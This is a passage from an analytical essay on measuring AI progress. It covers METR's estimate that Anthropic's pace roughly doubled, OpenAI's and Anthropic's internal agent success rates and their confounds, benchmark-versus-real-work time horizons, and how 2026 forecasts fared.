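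That assumption determines how much added ability a gain near the top of a benchmark represents. Under the logistic curve in Ho and colleagues' formula, going from 90% to 95% takes 1.8 times as much added ability as going from 50% to 60%. If task difficulty follows a normal distribution instead, it takes 1.4 times as much. The two curves are nearly identical through the middle of the range, so it is hard to tell from ordinary results which one fits better. But much of the newest models' improvement is near the top, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A curve that counts the last few percentage points as a larger gain in ability therefore makes recent growth look faster.

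One way to reduce this dependence is to model each question separately. Epoch AI did this in its work on whether capabilities have accelerated, giving each question its own difficulty and slope, so that the spread of difficulty within a benchmark is estimated from the data. The method still assumes a logistic curve for each question, and it needs results for individual questions, which developers often don't publish.

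Including the unreleased models raises the estimated ratio from 1.7 to 1.9, Infobae notes. They also extend the period after the supposed bend and, according to Brinsa, make a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. If the lead over the old trend line had stopped growing after Mythos Preview, adding later models would have lowered the ratio.

METR dates an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. This works only if the released models are dated the same way. If staff typically get a model a month before the public, and an analyst dated the released models by public release, the newest model's gains would seem to have taken 11 months instead of 12. A true ratio of 1.9 would come out at about 2.1.

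METR's overall judgement draws on the hidden evidence as well as the index. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but some disagreed. Their range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast is a better guide to the uncertainty than the formal interval. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the speed-up extends to broader work.

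Anthropic's own figures were close to this before METR published. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

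Data like these can't distinguish a figure just under 2 from one just over it, but the difference can matter for policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The slope probably changed. All the published ratios are above 1, and the unreleased models fit a bend better than a single jump. But a ratio of 1.1 would be very hard to distinguish from no change, and METR can't rule out the assumptions that lead to it based on how well they fit the data.

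### Why Anthropic sped up

A bend in the trend line shows when growth changed but not why. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the speed-up is the extra 0.9. AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7, so without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then multiply Anthropic's rate of progress by roughly 1.6. If the pace were only 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% share would be about 0.24, so uncertainty about the speed-up also makes AI's contribution uncertain.

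Some evidence for AI's role comes from how people at Anthropic work. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that coding up a single idea once took a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone. The researcher said that with AI's help, they now test far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way without doing it autonomously. Anthropic staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

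Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues in a METR note that this increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. He uses standard economic models of production and assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

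In one common model of this kind, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to a power equal to coding's share of the work. If that share is one third and everything else is unchanged, 8 times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or 2, times the output. If the share is one fifth, it gives about 1.5 times the output. If AI writes longer code than people did, the true gain is smaller in both cases.

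In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express describes this as double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Even an accurate figure for staff productivity wouldn't equal the speed-up in model progress, which can be much smaller. Brinsa writes that an experiment which takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can produce nothing worth keeping.

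One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the bend begins. Its 80% guess applies to October 2026, so AI may have sustained and increased a speed-up that began for other reasons. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. METR acknowledges that the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that uses those years as the baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

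Catching up could explain the whole gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Suppose Anthropic was half a year behind the leading developer in October 2025 and level with the leading edge a year later, and that both had previously grown at the same rate. If Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate during that year, the frontier as a whole made only 1.4. Epoch AI's index also fits this account, with the best public models gaining a steady 14 to 15 points a year, but it leaves out the unreleased models on which METR's case partly depends.

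Revenue trends can look different for an industry than for its individual companies. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. Revenue on that scale also pays for more researchers, so a company can gain on its competitors through hiring even if its training compute grows no faster than before.

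Catching up and AI assistance would affect the next few releases differently. If Anthropic sped up mainly because it was behind, its growth should fall back towards the industry's rate after it has led for a while. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic should keep moving further above its old trend, and other developers that rely as heavily on AI should begin to rise above theirs.

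## From test tasks to engineering work in use

The benchmarks and indices covered so far all score test tasks. AI developers also have records of the agents their own staff use every day, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published success rates for this work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, working without human help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. This is fast progress, but from a much lower base than the tests suggest. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing METR tasks that would take a person about 12 hours.

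### How OpenAI scores everyday work

Everyday work lacks the written task, human completion times and automatic grader that come with a test, so OpenAI has to estimate them afterwards. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether its researchers' tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It kept only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users off the chart.

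Leaving out the unclear cases can make the measured success rate quite inaccurate. If 30 tasks in 100 had an unclear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70, the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Leaving them out distorts the trend only if unclear cases become more common or more of them are failures, which could easily happen as people give agents vaguer work.

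OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Those two months can therefore be compared with each other, but linking them to the September chart would require running both methods on the same months.

Success without help is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes would have more than doubled the success rate. A researcher may step in just to save a few minutes, so an intervention doesn't always mean the model would have failed without it.

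The rate therefore also depends on how closely people watch the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A researcher running four agents has less time to interrupt any of them, so a task that would once have prompted early intervention may now run to the end and count as an unaided success, even if the agent is no better.

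Each point on OpenAI's curve represents a month rather than a release, so it reflects the models, harnesses and budgets staff were using at the time. Median spending on agents rose from $1,500 per researcher per day in September to $2,400 in October, at list prices. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's possible reasons for the rise include more activity, more expensive models and changes to the harness. Much of that money may have paid for more agents rather than longer attempts at each task, but the conditions clearly changed.

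### Good at watching, weak at building

OpenAI also broke down success by type of work for the period from 1 August to 18 October. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
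| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. The broader categories show a similar spread, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

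Surprisingly, the lowest rate is for writing code, which most engineering benchmarks test and which developers can most easily train for. One possible reason is that code serving millions of users has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, while a SWE-bench fix only has to pass its tests. But the kinds of work may also differ in length. If most monitoring tasks take 20 minutes and most inference tasks take a day, the gap between 79% and 25% is weak evidence of which kind suits agents better.

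### When the mix of tasks changes

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the work they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure the models alone. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose agents do only two kinds of work. Between March and October, they improve from 70% to 79% at monitoring and from 15% to 25% at inference code. The October rates are OpenAI's, and the rest of the example is invented.

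| Monitoring as a share of all tasks | Overall success in March | Overall success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 26% | 36% |
| Rises from 20% to 50% | 26% | 52% |
| Falls from 50% to 20% | 43% | 36% |

The agents improve by the same amount in every row. But the gain looks more than twice its real size when people give them more easy work, and the agents seem to get worse when people give them more hard work.

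There is some evidence of how the mix of work changed at OpenAI. In January, research and infrastructure code used the most agent tokens. By August every category had grown, and OpenAI highlights the increases in technical help and monitoring. Agents had their highest success rates at those two kinds of work in the autumn, so part of the rise in success rates could come from the change in mix. Comparing tasks of equal length only partly prevents this, because length doesn't measure difficulty. If a person would have spent three hours watching a training run, it counts as a three-hour task even if each check is easy.

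OpenAI also reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, which would push the success rate down. The published figures don't show which change was larger. OpenAI could settle much of this by holding the mix fixed:

adjusted October rate = Σ (share of kind k in March × success rate for kind k in October)

In the second row of the table, the adjusted October rate is 36%, so 16 of the 26 points came from the change in the mix of work. The adjustment doesn't account for changes within a kind of work, such as a move from simple monitoring jobs to difficult ones. Giving the new model a sample of the old tasks would account for those changes too, if OpenAI could restore the original code and data.

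A success rate also leaves out the work that people do themselves. Suppose researchers gave agents 20% of their work in March and 60% in October, and agents succeeded at half of that work both times. The success rate would stay at 50%, even though the share of all work completed by agents tripled from 10% to 30%.

Anthropic publishes a measure that includes the rest of the work. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights each task by the time it would take a human, and Claude generated some of the ratings.

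This measure has its own weakness, because it can rise when Claude only adds new work. A team might have 100 hours of work, none of it led by Claude. If Claude then takes on jobs that would have taken a person 35 hours but that nobody would otherwise have done, it leads 26% of the new total of 135 hours, even though the team still does all its original work itself. This may be happening at Anthropic, which says its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and clean-up jobs that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

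METR found that its randomised trials, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI on a task, no longer fully avoid these problems. Developers chose their work partly by where they expected AI to speed it up. If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps them most, the trial will understate the gain. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

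### Anthropic's 76%

Anthropic divides its staff's Claude Code sessions into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. In open-ended tasks, the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. That is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, about twice the gain of 1.05 that OpenAI saw on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

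Here too, engineers choose which tasks to give Claude. In November 2025, they may have given it open-ended problems mainly when they were stuck themselves. By the following May, they may have been giving it any problem they hadn't yet specified. Those problems would count as equally open-ended but be much easier on average. The reverse is also possible, since engineers who trust a model more may give it harder problems. Anthropic says that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations in the rates, but a steady change would also distort the long-term trend.

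A Claude model judges the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This standard has the same problem as OpenAI's, because busy users make fewer corrections. An engineer who notices a mistake the next day and fixes it by hand also leaves no correction in the session. The judge may share the agent's blind spots and accept a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Anthropic could check for this by having engineers grade a random sample of old and new sessions without knowing which model did the work.

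Anthropic gives a convincing example of success on an open-ended problem. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. But the result was easy to check, because the jobs either crashed or kept running. Success at such tasks is weak evidence about work where nobody can tell for months whether the answer was right.

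Anthropic's 76% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% or 46%, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI groups them by length, and each company uses its own judge.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* is the sharpest critique of the benchmark curves. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published its figures with the Gemini Argon release. Benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He argues that the gap is growing.

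On the benchmark side, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% time horizons, counting about five points as a doubling of the horizon. His ratios imply horizons of roughly 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's. Both are longer than the 4 hours he reads off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, so both estimates depend on the conversion holding beyond most of the data it is based on.

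The real-work side needs a fitted curve as well. METR's formula can be applied to OpenAI's two October figures, treating the bands as tasks of 170 and 340 minutes, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of 46% and 35% are −0.16 and −0.62, so

slope = 0.62 − 0.16 = 0.46 per doubling of task length

50% horizon = 170 / 2^(0.16 / 0.46) ≈ 133 minutes

80% horizon = 133 / 2^(1.39 / 0.46) ≈ 16 minutes

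The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted his figure upwards and this one is unadjusted. It is also sensitive to small changes in the rates, because the 80% point is three doublings below the 50% point and far outside the two bands. If the rate for the longer band were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be about 10 minutes.

Naam adjusts for failures the agent didn't cause, such as those due to ambiguous or unsolvable requests and errors in the tools it uses. He says the exact size of the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much, and the two-band curve supports this. If one task in ten were impossible for such reasons, the agents' success rates on the remaining tasks would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If one in five were impossible, the horizon would rise to 44 minutes. Either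 correction would change the horizon substantially, but even the larger one, which is less than threefold, is small compared with the 33-fold gap.

His claim that the gap is growing has weaker support. He compares June with October at 80% success and finds much slower growth than METR's trend predicts. The same two-band calculation for March and October gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
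|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 133 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon has barely changed, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon has doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. The two rows differ because October's curve is flatter, meaning that success falls less steeply as tasks get longer. Agents may have improved especially at long tasks, or monitoring may now make up more of the long bands. Vague requests and broken tools would also flatten the curve, since they cause failures at every task length. October's 50% horizon deserves more trust than its 80% horizon because it lies inside one of the published bands.

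### How much of the gap remains

Part of the gap comes from measuring human time in two ways. METR's times are for people new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam grants that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind METR's times. A job that METR would rate at 10 hours could then count as a one-hour task at OpenAI. The table shows the gap after a full tenfold correction.

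| Comparison | Benchmark horizon divided by real-work horizon | After the tenfold correction |
|---|---|---|
| Google at 80%, Naam's figures | 41 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI at 80%, Naam's figures | 33 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI at 80%, against 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | 15 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI at 50%, against METR's working week for GPT-6 Astra | 18 | 1.8 |

The third row probably understates the gap, because by October OpenAI's staff had models newer than Mythos Preview. The last row compares METR's November estimate, taken as 40 hours, with the 133 minutes calculated above.

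Tenfold is the upper end of the range, and the right correction depends on whose working time OpenAI estimated, which it describes only as the time "a human" would take. If its classifier estimated the time for one of the company's own researchers, most of the correction applies. If it estimated the time for an ordinary skilled programmer, METR's scale and OpenAI's already match, and nearly all of Naam's gap is real.

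Missing context is another reason to expect lower scores at work. METR's instructions have to contain everything a newcomer needs, while a researcher's request may rely on something said in last week's meeting. An agent that guesses wrong then fails a task that a colleague would have done easily. Scores on real work therefore understate what the model could do with good instructions. Missing context does limit how much work agents take over, but companies can reduce that limit by writing more down.

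The choice of tasks could bias the horizon either way. Researchers won't delegate jobs they expect the agents to fail, which makes the agents look better. But if an easy 10-minute job takes 5 minutes to explain, researchers will often do it themselves, so the short tasks they do delegate will be harder than average, which makes the agents look worse.

Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over at work. OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the half-day tasks they receive unless someone helps, and measuring task time differently doesn't change that. His 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are much less secure, since most of their size could come from how people estimated human time. Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, so a stall in real work seems unlikely.

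Agents with such failure rates can still be worth a lot. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of value. But an agent that fails half the time is useful when its failures are quick to spot. TechRadar reports that spotting them is often the problem, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

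### Work that calls for judgement

Automatic tests miss many such mistakes. In its November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement, including the one in which models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

METR chose these tasks because they resemble parts of AI research that are hard to train for. A decision such as which research direction to pursue may not give reinforcement learning a clear signal of success for months. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that these tasks are just harder than the others. To tell the two apart, METR would need judgement tasks that people find easy and models still fail.

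The evaluation-design task can't yet produce an improvement curve, because no model has scored above zero. A finer rating, such as how much work a researcher would need to do to make each design usable, would show progress earlier.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a longer test of judgement. A team based mainly at Princeton gave frontier agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up or remember them. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

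The agents' records show where they went wrong. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews contained many of the objections the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

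Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. But the failures in the records don't depend on the reviewers' taste, and they help explain how agents can do well on tasks of a few hours and badly on a project of several days. In a short task with a fixed goal, an agent has little need to notice that its whole approach is wrong.

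OpenAI staff still credit people with most of the important ideas. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees attributed the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra to humans, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This may be a first sign that models are contributing more to ideas from one release to the next. But the evidence is a few people's recollections, and credit is hard to divide when an idea comes up during a long exchange with an agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

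### More code and more finished work

Companies can count code, experiments and hours of agent time much more easily than useful results. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In October, OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its available computing power had also grown a great deal.

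Finished work grows more slowly than code when another step, such as review, limits output. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and has time to review 15. If agents raise the number written to 80, the team can complete only 15, so its finished work rises 1.5-fold while its code rises 8-fold. The team could skip some reviews, but then the finished changes would include more faulty ones. OpenAI makes the same point about research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort. It doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its counts of code and experiments.

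Anthropic is trying to speed up the reviews too. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The estimate is based on known bugs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have to read. Anthropic's staff don't all agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, the growth in the amount of code understates the improvement, because a line of Claude's code was worth more in 2026 than a year earlier.

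OpenAI's mathematics results show that a model's output can still need a lot of checking after it is released. The company released results from an internal model on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, with more corrections later in the month. A count of finished manuscripts on the day of release would have included the ones later withdrawn or revised.

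Some of the best evidence that models do useful engineering work is a fall in errors and requests for help. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years' pay. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that the requests have moved to. Attendance has also fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

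## Forecasts made by extending the curve

Extending a trend line takes only a starting value, a doubling time and a date. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and a trend that doubles every 131 days would reach 37 hours a year later. The possible error in that figure is harder to estimate. Several forecasters published similar figures for 2026, and some of them can be checked against METR's November results.

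### The prediction interval

The five 2025 models that gave a doubling time of 118 days also show how uncertainty grows with distance. Extended to 24 November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5's release, their line reaches 50 hours. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, and here the observation is the horizon of one new model. The 95% interval extends either side of the line by this many doublings:

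3.18 × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical gap between a model and the line (0.31 doublings), n is the number of models, and x − x̄ is the forecast date's distance from their average release date (523 days). The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of single models, since the next release will miss the line as earlier ones did. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The three terms add up to 1 + 0.2 + 6.0 = 7.2, so the interval extends 2.6 doublings either way, from 8 to about 310 hours.

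The interval for the trend line itself omits the 1, which accounts for how far a single model may fall from the line. It runs from 9 to 270 hours, hardly narrower than the interval for a single model. A year beyond the data, uncertainty in the slope contributes more than four fifths of the variance, so a single model's deviation from the line matters little. That deviation matters more within the range of the data. For a release in June 2025, the line is accurate to within a factor of 1.4, while a single model could miss it by a factor of 2.1.

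The formula doesn't fully cover errors in the test. In a March note, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often doubles or halves a horizon, because only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals around the horizons by another 14%. Errors that all models share largely cancel in a forecast of METR's next result on the same tasks, but they remain in a forecast of what a model could do elsewhere. The suite also had no task longer than 30 hours, so METR couldn't have confirmed a 50-hour horizon on the tasks used for the forecast.

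The formula also assumes that the trend continues. Ho and colleagues tested the forecast they would have made by extending their capability index in September 2024. It was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. They chose that date because it was close to the worst case.

A forecaster can watch for such changes, but false alarms are common. In simulations where the pace of progress doubled, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected the change within two to three months. It also signaled a speed-up in 38% of the simulations where the pace stayed the same. If a forecaster starts with a one-in-five chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm raises that to only about 40%, even if the method never misses a real change.

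### A check after one year

METR's three doubling times for suite 1.1 differ because they start in different years. The table extends each from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Doubling time | Forecast for mid-September 2026 | Forecast for 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 15 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 25 hours | 37 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 53 hours | 92 hours |

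The only published figure for METR's November update is second-hand. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 131-day forecast for November looks almost exactly right.

But Astra came out in September, and METR's trend lines use models' release dates, so the September column is the fairer comparison. There, 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above the 131-day forecast and 0.4 below the 89-day one. Measured to September, growth from Opus 4.5 to Astra is about one doubling every 100 days, compared with every 126 days if measured to November.

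The new suite makes the result less certain. When METR changed suites in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, though the model hadn't changed. With a shift that large in either direction, 40 hours on the new suite could equal anywhere from 26 to 62 hours on the old one. That range includes the September forecast at the 89-day rate (53 hours) and just misses the one at the 131-day rate (25 hours). METR's March correction matters less. It lowered Opus 4.5's horizon to 293 minutes, which would reduce the November forecasts to 18, 34 and 84 hours. The check is fairly clear evidence against the 196-day rate, but it doesn't show which of the other two is more accurate.

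### How the named forecasts fared

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she explains that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

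METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, if METR could measure it. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She also pointed to agents that had built a browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though those projects had much more exact specifications than METR's tasks.

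METR's November result of 40 hours is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Her March guess could still prove closer, since METR's latest trend would give a model released at the very end of December a horizon of nearly 80 hours. Her central guess moved by two doublings in about two months, largely because of one model whose horizon had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That seems like a large revision for one measurement, even if it was in the right direction.

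The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives METR's leading estimate as 3.1 hours, for a model released in April. METR published that result in May, with more than seven months of the year left. At four months per doubling, models would close the remaining gap of 0.13 doublings in about two weeks, so growth would have to almost stop for the panel to be right.

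*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated the length of the tasks AI could complete. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, its chart showed that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. If "months" means two working months of 167 hours each, METR's figure of one working week is about three doublings short, or 11 months behind at the current rate. But METR also found that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, which thezvi puts several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may have expected too much growth in task length from a given research speed-up, or METR may have overestimated the speed-up.

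METR's Anthropic report led the AI Futures Project to publish new timelines in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", meaning a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees with the project and puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that many forecasters were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace.

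Ho and colleagues made the longest-range forecast of the group, in late 2025. If frontier ability grows by 0.55 units a year, it would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, which they translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval: 2.6 to 30). These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, so reading them as working weeks would understate the forecast about fourfold. The forecast is also sensitive to rounding, because their formula converts 4.4 units to 11 calendar weeks and 4.5 units to nearly 17.

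The upper end of the 17-week forecast's interval is 11.5 times the lower end. Three years of growth at 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, the two ends of the slope's interval, would produce almost exactly that ratio. The forecast's interval therefore seems to leave out the scatter of individual models around the trend and the errors in converting ability to hours.

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. For October 2026, the same line gives 3.3 units, or about 33 hours, which is close to METR's working week. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, based on Anthropic's version of the index, was also close.

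Malo and colleagues designed a check that more forecasters could copy. They fit the trend only to frontier models released before the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025, then compare its predictions with later models. A rough version needs only two models. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Growth at the same rate would have given a horizon of about 4 hours by April 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the older trend's prediction was too low by at least two doublings after 16 months.

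Malo and colleagues extend their own fit, which has a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval of 102 to 154), to horizons of up to a working year. They get their ranges by repeatedly resampling the models, so the ranges include uncertainty from which models are in the data but not from METR's choice of tasks.

Most of the cautious forecasts of test results were therefore too low in 2026. This is weak evidence about how such forecasts do in general, because the forecasts here all depended on the same few releases. A fast year made the cautious ones wrong together, as a slow year would have done to the bold ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, points out that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, meaning whether events given an 80% chance happen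 80% of the time.

### What has to keep growing

A line fitted to release dates has time as its only input, but developers have improved their models partly by spending more on computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed and only methods improved, ability would grow by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the actual 0.55. By their conversion, the doubling time of the horizon would lengthen from about 4 months to 7.5. Their range for the estimate is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which corresponds to doubling times from 22 months down to 4.5. A real freeze in compute could slow progress more than this, because researchers also need chips to test new methods.

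*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's compute, increasing it tenfold takes only 9% more compute in total, but once it uses half, the same increase requires 5.5 times as much total compute. METR's November doubling time of about 110 days is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hasn't yet appeared on METR's tasks, though it's too early to judge the forecast for 2027.

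METR's staff looked for obstacles inside Anthropic and saw no evidence of major ones in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, the staff's understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and they aren't confident in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis from METR's report.

A forecast also depends on what caused the recent growth. METR credits AI itself with most of Anthropic's speed-up. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Growth that depends on spending lasts only as long as investors keep paying, and investors watch the curve. The Indian Express writes that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars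 on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve going. A forecast of rapid progress can therefore help bring about the spending that makes it true, and a few disappointing releases could reduce that spending.

### If AI shortens the doublings

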